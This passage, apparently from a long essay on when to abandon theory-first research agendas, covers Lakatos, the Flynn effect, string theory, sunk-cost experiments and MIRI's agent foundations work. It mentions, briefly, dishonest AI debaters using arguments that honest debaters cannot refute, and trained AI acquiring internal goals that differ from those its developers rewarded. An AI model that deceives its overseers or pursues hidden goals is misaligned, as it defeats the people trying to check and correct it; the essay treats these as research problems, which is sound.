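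Other philosophers have questioned Musgrave's reasoning. *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (online 2022) examines in detail his deductive argument that methodologies give advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Musgrave himself co-wrote, mentions his attempt but still calls answering Feyerabend an open problem.

### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

In 1974, Peter Urbach applied Lakatos's criteria, with Lakatos's active help, to research on why average IQ scores differ between groups. One programme attributed the differences to environment and its rival to heredity. Urbach concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

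In 1987, James Flynn reported that IQ scores in fourteen countries had risen greatly from one generation to the next. The higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers, so the two groups were genetically alike and heredity could not explain the gap. This discovery, now known as the Flynn effect, showed that environments could produce very large differences between groups, though it did not by itself establish the cause of every other group difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it put the environmental programme ahead.

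Lakatos always said that degenerating programmes could recover, so in one sense the reversal doesn't contradict him. But funders who followed his advice about money would have withdrawn support from the environmental programme in 1974, thirteen years before the evidence turned in its favour. This case shows that such a verdict can prove wrong within a researcher's working life, even when Lakatos himself helped to reach it, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

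Whether the Flynn effect counts as progress depends on which version of the criteria one uses. If nobody in the environmental programme had predicted the rise in IQ scores, then by Lakatos's original standard its supporters only explained the rise after it was discovered, which he treated as a sign of stagnation. Zahar's amendment would give them credit, because they had not devised the programme to explain rising scores.

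### Programmes with nothing to score

These disputes are about how to interpret tests. A theory-first agenda may have no tests to interpret, in which case its empirical progress can't be judged. Lakatos thought a young programme should have temporary protection from powerful rivals. His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms. It lagged for decades behind a theory that described heat without atoms, and pulled ahead only in 1905, when Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used atoms to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. But Lakatos does not say how long the protection should last, so researchers and funders need some other way to tell whether a protected programme is making progress.

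One possible substitute is growth in testable content, meaning that each version of a theory makes more definite claims about the world, whether or not anyone can check them yet. Lakatos's history of Newton's work shows how this can happen with little help from observation. Newton began with a single point planet and a fixed point sun. His own third law implied that the planet also pulls on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the pulls between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, which caused mathematical difficulties that delayed his *Principia* by more than ten years. After that he worked on spinning balls and on the pulls between planets, and only then began to look more anxiously at the facts.

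Newton must have known that his first models were false, and roughly how he would replace them. An observer could have seen his progress from the models themselves, because each one described the actual solar system more closely. A theory-first agenda could show similar progress if its researchers listed the simplifications in their current model and removed them one by one. Milner's 1957 revision of Hebb's theory would also have scored well on this measure because it committed the theory to inhibitory neurons, but the years of neglect that followed would not have scored well.

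Researchers can also inflate a theory's testable content by attaching an unrelated prediction, which doesn't improve the theory. Lakatos called this the tacking paradox, and answered that additions must be connected to the original theory by more than the word "and". Another danger in alignment is that a group can easily make bold claims about superintelligence that nobody can check until someone builds it. Such claims should count for little unless the group can describe an earlier system or an instrument that would test them.

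Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) offers a second substitute, which counts conceptual problems as well as empirical ones. A theory has a conceptual problem if it contradicts itself, if its main terms are vague, or if it conflicts with another theory that people have good reason to believe. Solving such a problem is progress even without a new observation. Laudan thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems, but may reasonably pursue the one now making the fastest progress. This explains why people could sensibly work on Galileo's physics when Aristotle's still solved many more problems.

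One advantage of Laudan's proposal for theory-first agendas is that their researchers already produce the relevant evidence, in the form of definitions and proofs. But a high rate of progress is easiest to achieve early on, before anyone has solved the easy problems. A group can also keep its rate high by solving problems it created itself.

Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of drifting away from his original question, in a programme that was never meant to predict observations. Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. This led him to smaller problems, which led to smaller ones still. He solved enough of them for the programme to look successful, but he ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos may have developed his idea of a degenerating programme for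 this philosophical case before he applied it to science.

Lakatos did not object to a programme changing its question, as long as the new question was at least as interesting as the old one. His complaint about Carnap suggests a check that Laudan's count lacks. For each problem a group has solved, someone should be able to explain how the solution helps answer the question the group started with. If these explanations get longer every year, the agenda is probably degenerating, even if every proof is correct.

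### The case of string theory

Physicists have faced this problem with string theory, according to which the basic constituents of nature are tiny vibrating strings. They have developed it since around 1970, but no experiment has tested it directly, because the strings could be detected only at energies far beyond those of any existing collider. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists nevertheless have three good reasons to trust it. First, they have searched hard for another theory that unites gravity with the other forces and have not found a satisfactory one. Second, the theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Its inventors wanted to describe the strong nuclear force, and physicists later realised that it contains a particle with the properties expected of a carrier of gravity. Third, earlier theories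 in particle physics that had similar support went on to pass their tests. For example, Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012.

Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave the argument from a lack of alternatives a mathematical form in 2015. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that a scientific problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many. If there are few, the theory that scientists already have is right with a probability of 50%, and if there are many, 10%. Its overall probability is therefore 30%. Suppose also that a serious search for alternatives comes back empty 80% of the time if there are few solutions, and 40% of the time if there are many. After an empty search, it is twice as likely that there are few solutions as that there are many, and the theory's probability becomes

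(2/3 × 50%) + (1/3 × 10%) ≈ 37%

The failure to find an alternative has raised the probability a little. But if nobody seriously searched, nobody would have found one in either case, and the probability stays at 30%. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how many capable people have looked. In a small field where one group works on a problem in its own way, the argument provides almost no support.

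The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a different theory of quantum gravity, objects that there are alternatives. He also points to supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, for reasons much like those Dawid describes, but it has not. The record of untested theories in physics is therefore worse than it looks when only the successes are counted. George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in *Nature* in 2014 that excusing theories from experimental tests would damage the public standing of science. Dawid answers that he wants his arguments to guide physicists while they wait for data, and that the arguments rest on earlier theories that passed tests.

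The two theories of the brain suggest that a lack of alternatives is a poor guide outside physics too. Hebb defended the cell assembly partly by arguing that it had no good alternative, and supporters of binding by synchrony could point out that having a separate neuron for every combination of features was unworkable. But Treisman's attention theory was a workable alternative to synchrony, and the most direct tests later favoured an account of that kind. The same form of argument supported both theories, although the cell assembly fared much better.

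Dawid's argument from past successes is hard to use in alignment, because the field has no series of untested theories that later passed their tests. His argument from unexpected explanations applies best. It resembles Zahar's amendment, because both give a theory credit for solving a problem its inventors did not have in mind. For instance, if a definition devised for one kind of AI failure turned out to clarify another, that would be a modest reason to keep working on it. But a vague theory can seem to explain almost anything, so the definition would have to be precise enough that it might have failed to apply.

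### Judging mathematical work

Before he wrote about physics, Lakatos studied how mathematicians improve their theorems. *Proofs and Refutations*, which he published as articles in 1963–64, is an imaginary discussion between a teacher and students about solids with flat faces. The teacher offers a proof, due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

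The students find counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with diagonal joins at its corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A mathematician could save the theorem by declaring that these are not proper solids, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, or by restricting the theorem to solids without holes. But this restriction also excludes a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, which gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, as the theorem requires. If mathematicians keep adding exceptions, they may end up with the empty claim that the answer is 2 for all solids for which the answer is 2.

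Finding where the proof goes wrong is more useful. Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the picture frame. The counterexample therefore exposes an assumption, which mathematicians can now state as a condition, or they can look for a more general rule that also covers the frame. Motterlini (2002) explains in *Reconstructing Lakatos* that a counterexample is valuable because it shows which step to replace. If it contradicts the conclusion but none of the stated assumptions, there must be a hidden assumption. If it contradicts an assumption but not the conclusion, the theorem may be true for a different reason.

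This gives reviewers a way to judge a theory-first agenda without running experiments on future systems. Barnes's experiments on debate, for instance, exposed an assumption that an honest debater who knows a conclusion is false can find the mistake behind it. Theorists could respond by proving that debate works whenever arguments are simple enough for the honest side to find the mistake, but that theorem wouldn't cover the arguments a dishonest system would have most reason to use. Theorists would make more progress by finding rules under which debate works even if the honest side can't locate the mistake.

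A reviewer can judge the agenda by its results over several years. If the theorems cover more cases from weaker assumptions, the agenda is improving. If researchers respond to each counterexample by excluding more cases, and the remaining cases look less and less like real AI systems, it is degenerating, much as Carnap's programme did. This method can't show that a neural network satisfies the assumptions of even the best theorem, so it can support a decision to continue but not a claim that the agenda has succeeded.

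Lakatos once thought that this pattern could also be used to tell when to give up. In handwritten notes that Motterlini found in Lakatos's archive, he adapted it to empirical science as eight steps, ending with the rejection of a theory after its "saturation point". He later changed his mind, writing in a footnote to his main paper on research programmes that there is no natural saturation point, because nobody can predict the limits of what people will invent to improve a theory.

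## Do scientists persist because of what they have already invested?

Even if theories have no natural point of exhaustion, researchers may have bad reasons for continuing to work on them. One such reason may be the sunk cost effect, which *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. Nobody can recover what they have already spent, so only future costs and benefits should affect the choice. A researcher who stays because they have already spent twelve years on an agenda has given no reason to expect the next year to go well.

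Psychologists use a related term, escalation of commitment, for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for the bad results. If either effect is strong among scientists, outsiders can learn little about an agenda's prospects from a group's determination to continue it.

### The classic experiments

Barry Staw demonstrated escalation in a 1976 experiment with business students. The students played an executive who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then divided a second sum between the two. Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about 65% of the new money. Students gave it less than half when it had done well or when somebody else had made the first choice. Arkes and Blumer point out that giving more money after bad results contradicts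 the common-sense prediction that people would change course.

Arkes and Blumer separated the effect of past spending from that of personal responsibility. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. Other students read that an employee had just suggested spending a final $1 million on such a plane, with the same competitor already selling a better one. Of these 60 students, 10 agreed to spend the money.

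The second group might have refused because a plane that cost $1 million sounded shoddy, so the researchers raised the price to $10 million for a new group. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But these students had to spend ten times as much as those who were finishing a plane, so neither comparison matched both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost. Still, the gap between 85% and 17% is probably too large for this flaw to explain fully.

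Students who imagined having already invested were also more optimistic. They rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 34 for those who imagined no prior investment. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or whether people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either would be a problem for theory-first research, which produces few results that could correct an inflated estimate.

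Economics training made little difference. Given a choice between two ski trips on the same weekend, about a third of students chose the more expensive one even though they expected to enjoy the other more. The proportion was nearly the same among students who had never taken economics and those whose economics lecturer had taught them about sunk costs that semester.

These were all imaginary choices, so Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a theatre. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University paid the full $15 or got a discount of $2 or $7, at random. The researchers left out six people who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

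This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Price made no significant difference over the whole season, and the result for the first half passed the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although it left buyers with a much smaller sunk cost.

### Real money and real effort

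Staw and others soon repeated and extended his experiment, mostly with similar results, but recent attempts have been less successful. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists that failure and one other attempt, which had mixed results.

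Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, compared hypothetical choices with choices about real money. In their laboratory task, participants made a first investment, whose size the researchers varied, to start a project, and then decided whether to pay more to finish it or to stop. When the money was real, participants who had invested more were less likely to continue, which is the reverse of the sunk cost effect. The usual effect appeared in hypothetical scenarios.

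*Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that the reversal held even for participants who had shown a strong sunk cost bias in the scenarios. Responsibility for the first investment also made no difference, although it is central to Staw's account. People with a stronger dislike of waste did not react more to sunk costs either, which counts against Arkes and Blumer's explanation that people continue to avoid looking wasteful. Negrini and colleagues suggest that people who dislike risk, and who think about the project separately from the rest of their money, may not want to gamble again after a large outlay.

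Laboratory tasks last about an hour, and the participants have no reputation to protect. The economist Marius Guenzel studied sunk costs outside the laboratory, in acquisitions by publicly held firms. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reports his finding that sunk costs affected whether firms later sold the businesses they had bought. Standard economics predicts no relationship. But managers who sell an expensive acquisition have to explain the purchase to shareholders, so the firms may have behaved this way for reasons that have little to do with how individuals think about money.

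Researchers mostly invest effort, and until recently the evidence on whether past effort makes people persist was poor. One experiment had found that people stuck with a product after working harder to choose it, but direct attempts to replicate the result failed. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) tried a different design in *Throwing good effort after bad*. Their participants saw a series of "projects", each with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. To invest in a project, they had to solve a demanding arithmetic problem in a few seconds. Some projects required only one problem, but in others participants then learned that they would have to solve a second or lose any chance of a reward. The researchers compared decisions about whether to continue these projects with decisions about whether to start projects of the same difficulty and odds.

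People were much more willing to work on a project they had already worked on. This was true of 84% of the 36 laboratory participants and 92% of the 89 in an online replication. The amount of earlier effort mattered less. Solving a hard problem first, rather than an easier one, made people more likely to continue only when the next problem was also hard.

The effect is large, but sunk effort may not be the whole cause. Participants had also spent more time on the projects they continued, and Bogdanov and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of time from that of effort. Solving one hard problem may also have made people more confident about the next. Participants reached the second decision only in projects they had agreed to start, so they may have been more likely to face it at moments when they felt like doing arithmetic.

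The experiments with effort and with money conflict less than they seem to. Bogdanov and colleagues found that having started made a large difference and the amount invested a small one. Negrini and colleagues varied only the amount. People may be reluctant to leave things unfinished but not keep careful track of what they have spent. If so, a researcher twelve years into an agenda would be little more attached to it than one two years in. This is uncertain, because Bogdanov and colleagues also cite several experiments in which past payments of real money made people continue.

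Other people's effort may matter too. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two preregistered experiments in which participants persisted more after a partner had put effort into a task, and also when they believed the partner could see their decision. Both conditions hold in a small research group, where everyone has worked on the same agenda and would notice if someone abandoned it.

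### What scientists say they would do

Few studies have examined scientists themselves. In *Scientists' commitment to underperforming research projects* (2015), 96 scientists each made 32 judgements about whether to continue with research projects that were doing badly. Those with more past success were more inclined to keep investing. The link was stronger for scientists whose professional networks were larger, closer and more approving. It was also stronger for those who communicated with their networks less often, which the researchers had not expected.

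A scientist who has rescued several failing projects may reasonably expect to rescue another, so past success, unlike a sunk cost, can be a good reason to persist. Persisting because colleagues approve is harder to defend. Their praise is good evidence about a project if they know the work and would criticise its flaws, but friends with a stake in the same work may not meet that condition. These results suggest that a successful theorist whose admiring colleagues seldom discuss the details is especially likely to continue for too long.

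However, the 96 scientists were judging scenarios, and they may not fund their real projects as they funded imaginary ones. Negrini and colleagues found that people with a strong bias in scenarios behaved in the opposite way with their own money. The scientists were also told that the project in the scenario was underperforming, whereas in a laboratory they would have to work that out, often from ambiguous results.

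Perignat and Fleming (2022), in *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, interviewed chemists in industry and universities about their real work and compared how the two groups deal with sunk costs. They argue that discovery usually takes longer and costs more than anyone expects, so chemists need optimism to get through setbacks, but the same optimism keeps them working when success has become very unlikely. Their recommendation, which is relevant to funders, is to use controls that make people decide from data whether to continue.

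Their interviews show that working chemists recognise the problem, but they can't establish how common it is. Chemists who know that an abandoned project failed may describe as stubbornness what seemed sensible at the time, while those whose projects succeeded are more likely to call the same behaviour perseverance. To find out how common the problem is, an interviewer would have to ask about a project's prospects before anyone knew the result, and compare the answers of people who had worked on it with those of people who had not.

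### Past effort as evidence

The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that much of what looks like a sunk cost fallacy is sensible behaviour. It quotes the economist Preston McAfee and his colleagues, who pointed out in 2007 that past investment often carries information about the future. A team that has finished nine of a project's ten known steps has less left to do than a team starting again. The nine finished steps are a reason to continue only because they leave less work to do.

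This argument can also count against continuing. Suppose that a mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that her method can solve a problem at all, and that if it can, she has a 20% chance of finding the solution in any given year. At the start, her chance of success in the coming year is 10%. After ten years without success, the probability that the method can work has fallen to

(0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 10%

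and her chance of success in the next year is only about 2%. The ten years should make her more pessimistic, because a method that worked would probably have produced something by then.

The right calculation depends on whether the work has known intermediate steps, as it does for the team that has finished nine of ten. A theorist waiting for one decisive insight is closer to the mathematician. She may feel that so many years of work must have brought her near the answer, but years without success suggest that it is further away. Most theory-first agendas fall between these cases, because researchers prove smaller results along the way but don't know how many more they need.

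McAfee's defence doesn't apply to the airline students, because the competitor's plane was better than theirs, and having nearly finished their own did not make it any more likely to sell.

### What it costs to change direction

Even if researchers ignore what they have already invested, they still have a reason to stay, because they are better at what they already do. Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues studied this in *Nature* in 2025, using 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. They measured how far a new paper had moved from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that the impact of scientists' work fell when they moved to a new topic, and fell more the further they moved. The researchers call this the pivot penalty.

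Poor earlier work by the researchers who move is unlikely to fully explain the penalty, because the team also found one when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew people into new topics. The penalty is still a limited guide to one person's decision. Citations measure how much a paper is used by other scientists, who may overlook good work by someone they don't know. The figures are also averages, and a mathematician who takes the same techniques to a neighbouring problem may lose very little.

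A penalty for switching agendas can make staying reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher's present agenda has a 4% chance of producing a result worth 100 units, for an expected value of 4. Another agenda has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 60, for an expected value of 6. If she were equally good at both, she should switch. But if switching would cut the impact of her work by 40%, the other agenda's expected value would fall to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, and she should stay.

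The skills she gained over the years matter to this calculation because they affect what she can achieve from now on, and she would partly lose them by moving. The time she spent is not itself a factor, so the answer would be the same if she had acquired those skills in an afternoon.

The advantage of staying is small, and modest changes reverse it:

| Situation | Value of staying | Value of switching | Better choice |
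|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher as described | 4 | 3.6 | Stay |
| Retraining halves the penalty to 20% | 4 | 4.8 | Switch |
| A bad result cuts the present agenda's chance of success to 3% | 3 | 3.6 | Switch |
| A newcomer equally prepared for either agenda | 4 | 6 | Choose the other agenda |

She should leave if the penalty is below one third, or if her agenda's chance of success falls below 3.6%. Her age also matters, because a five-year penalty takes up a small part of a thirty-year career but most of a six-year one. McAfee and his colleagues made the same point about projects in general, that people with little time left are less able to make up for what they lose by experimenting with something new.

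An agenda can be worth continuing for the researchers already working on it but not worth joining for a newcomer. If the experienced researcher tells a student that the agenda is worth pursuing because she is still working on it, she is giving a reason that applies only to herself. A field could go on this way for decades, with each generation reasonably staying in work that it should have advised the next not to begin.

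### When the leader of a field dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that grouped papers by topic, regardless of author, to identify the narrow subfields in which each scientist had recently worked. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

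After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%, relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by about 9%, and within five years this growth had made up for the decline. These outsiders published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers than before.

The newcomers mostly came from other fields and worked on the subfield's central questions. Almost all the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's existing work, which indicates that the newcomers brought different ideas. If those ideas could have been applied to the same questions earlier, other scientists had been staying away from promising research.

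Azoulay and colleagues examined why outsiders had stayed away while the stars were alive. Few of the stars could block rivals, since fewer than 1% sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist, and the growth was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Gatekeeping had more effect after the death, when fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's former collaborators controlled access to funding or journals. Tightly knit groups of collaborators also seem to have kept people out.

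These findings qualify the pivot penalty because they concern outsiders who moved into a field and did well. The two results are compatible. The pivot study compares researchers who moved far from their earlier work with those who stayed close to it, while Azoulay and colleagues compare fields. Perhaps only outsiders with unusually good ideas thought the field worth entering, and they may have stayed close to their own methods while changing the question. But anyone who uses the penalty as a general argument against newcomers has to explain why these newcomers wrote so many of the most-cited papers.

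The study does not show that the stars were clinging to failed theories. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", which concerns their status rather than their beliefs. They also note that other researchers found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. A field can therefore keep to one approach even if its leader would give it up on good evidence, because the people who might have produced that evidence are working elsewhere.

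They warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Much theory-first alignment work is also done in groups small enough for one person to have great influence, but these groups have few of the grant panels and journals through which collaborators in the life sciences kept outsiders away.

### Telling bad reasons from good ones

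Sunk costs and switching costs usually grow together. The researcher who has spent the most years on an agenda also has the most specialised skills, so her staying doesn't show which of the two is keeping her there. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary how much researchers had already invested while holding constant what they could expect from staying or switching.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts a 1991 experiment in which Maestripieri and Alleva tested whether the effort mouse mothers had already put into raising pups affected how hard they defended them. Some mothers had raised litters of four for eight days, and others had raised litters of eight. The researchers removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before they introduced a male intruder. If past effort mattered, these mothers should have fought harder than mothers who had only ever had four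 pups. The two groups fought equally hard, and mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either.

No experiment can vary how much of a career a scientist has already invested in an agenda. The most useful substitute is to compare the agenda's founders with people who have the relevant skills but have invested nothing in it. If these people see the same results and still choose to join, they must have a reason other than past investment. If only the founders rate the agenda's chances highly, they may know more than anyone else, or they may be inflating their estimates as the airline students did. The founders should be able to settle this by explaining what they know well enough to persuade a few people who have no stake in the agenda.

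Changes over time also help show whether a researcher is staying because of what she has already invested. If she has good reasons to stay, she should still lower her estimate of the agenda's prospects after a bad result, even if not by enough to leave. She should also become more willing to leave when leaving gets easier, for example when a funder offers to pay for two years of retraining. If she refuses an offer that removes most of the penalty for leaving, and can't name an advantage of her present work over the alternative, her skills no longer explain why she stays.

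The synchrony theory's record contains only some of this evidence. Singer's argument for continuing could persuade someone with nothing at stake. But people who continue because of sunk costs can also make good arguments, and may be especially motivated to look for them. His early success with the recordings from cats fits the pattern among the 96 scientists, but it would also fit if he had learned from that success that the approach worked.

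The researchers who changed their minds stayed close to their earlier work. Roelfsema could study his firing-rate theory with the same kind of recordings from the same area of the monkey brain, and Fries kept studying the gamma rhythm but proposed a different function for it. We would expect this if researchers avoid the pivot penalty by choosing nearby work. Attachment to gamma would also have kept Fries close to it, but it can't explain Roelfsema's choice.

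The record contains no measure of what the theory's supporters expected at the time. Their papers do not give the probability they put on binding by synchrony before and after monkeys traced curves without synchrony, what they would have worked on otherwise, or what they would have lost by switching. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether they persisted because of sunk costs. Somebody could have collected most of these facts in 2004 by sending a short questionnaire to the supporters and to neuroscientists with similar training who had never worked on the theory.

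## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute move away from theory?

The supporters of binding by synchrony left no record of how likely they thought their theory was to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, published much more about its hopes and disappointments. Its leaders gave up on one theoretical programme in 2020 and another in 2024, and people often mistake the first decision for the second.

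### What agent foundations was for

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on what it later called agent foundations, the attempt to precisely define ideas such as agency, optimisation and intelligence. Its first agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), includes four problems in designing reliable agents: how an AI could model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

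Standard theories of rational choice leave these problems out. They usually treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a player looking down at a chessboard, and assume it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about, has limited time to think, and might be able to rewrite its own program.

MIRI's theoretical research aimed at "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described in *2018 Update* as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can avoid their mistakes because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts. MIRI did not expect solutions to its theoretical problems to tell anyone how to build a safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder,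 compared alignment researchers to people trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

Soares thought this mattered because people could build a powerful AI without understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, and humans then used contraception, which prevents the reproduction that evolution had selected for. Training might likewise produce an AI whose internal goals differ from the ones its developers rewarded. Soares believed that researchers lacked the concepts even to state this problem precisely.

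How the research would lead to safer AI was less clear. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe the explanations as vague and separate four arguments that people had conflated. The most modest is that the research would help with some safety problems. The second is that nobody can align advanced AI while researchers are so confused about agency. The third is that researchers could find a theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. The most ambitious is that they could find a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI will behave, even one built by methods nobody understands.

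Only the prediction argument can be tested in an obvious way on existing systems, because a theory that covers every AI must cover today's. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made this argument, although John Wentworth, a researcher elsewhere, did. MIRI claimed less for its work, which made its arguments easier to defend but harder to check.

### Logical induction

One of the programme's main results concerns uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) opens with the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which most people would be unsure about. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating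 anything.

"Logical Induction" describes reasoners who need time to think, and it treats their probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, traders can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems over time, while traders look for prices that are wrong. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit, provided that a computer can work out the trader's strategy reasonably quickly.

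This condition has many consequences, one of which is that the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. The trader's profits would grow forever at limited risk, which the condition forbids.

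Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run an algorithm that meets the condition. Every day it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders, limiting how much each can lose, then finds prices at which the combination can make almost no money. If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to any particular one being a 7. According to the shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), logical inductors also place strong trust in their own reasoning. This is relevant to the problem of successors, because an AI that rewrites itself has to decide whether to trust its later self's conclusions.

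Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has serious limits. It uses computing power inefficiently, it does not choose actions, and most of its good properties hold only in the long run. They also prove that no computer program can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. If such a program existed, people could wait until the predicted day and, if the inductor still gave the statement a low probability, conclude that it has no proof. That would be a general method for deciding which statements have proofs, and no such method exists.

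### From the theorem to a real AI

A large language model does not run this algorithm. To apply the theorem to one, researchers would have to show that training makes the model's beliefs hard to exploit, and does so within a useful time. They would then need a theory of how the model turns beliefs into actions, a theory of its goals, and an argument that a system with these properties is safe. Any of these steps could fail even if the others succeeded.

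For the same reason, experiments on existing AI could not count against the agenda. If a language model gave contradictory probabilities to mathematical claims, this would show only that the model is not a logical inductor, and nobody had claimed it was. If someone ran the logical induction algorithm and got absurd probabilities for a year, the theorem would still be true, because it allows any finite number of bad probabilities. And if a training method made today's models behave well, Soares could reply that an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

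The agenda did face mathematical tests. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, proved that no computer could approximate the probabilities in an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues. A computer can approximate the probabilities in logical induction. But such tests can only show which answer to a problem is better, not whether solving the problem would make AI safer, which was what people disagreed about in agent foundations.

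### The second programme, and what failed in 2020

In 2017 MIRI began another line of research alongside agent foundations. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a neural network's numbers. They hoped systems built on different principles would be easier to understand. The team wrote software to test its intuitions but kept the technical details private by default, because MIRI feared some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

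Soares was optimistic in 2018, writing that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, but he acknowledged that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. By December 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to give it most of their effort.

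Soares was referring to the private search for an alternative to gradient descent, though people sometimes read his remark as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also limits the cuts to the research directions described in 2018. The strategy update presents new work on the foundations of agency as some of the year's most interesting. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. The agent foundations team continued for another three and a half years.

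The two programmes are easy to confuse because Soares had described them as attacks on the same sort of problem, and had warned that anybody unimpressed by logical induction would probably dislike the newer work too. If the newer work failed because its ideas were wrong, that would be some evidence against agent foundations. But Soares did not know whether the ideas were wrong, the team had carried them out badly, or the problem was very hard. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

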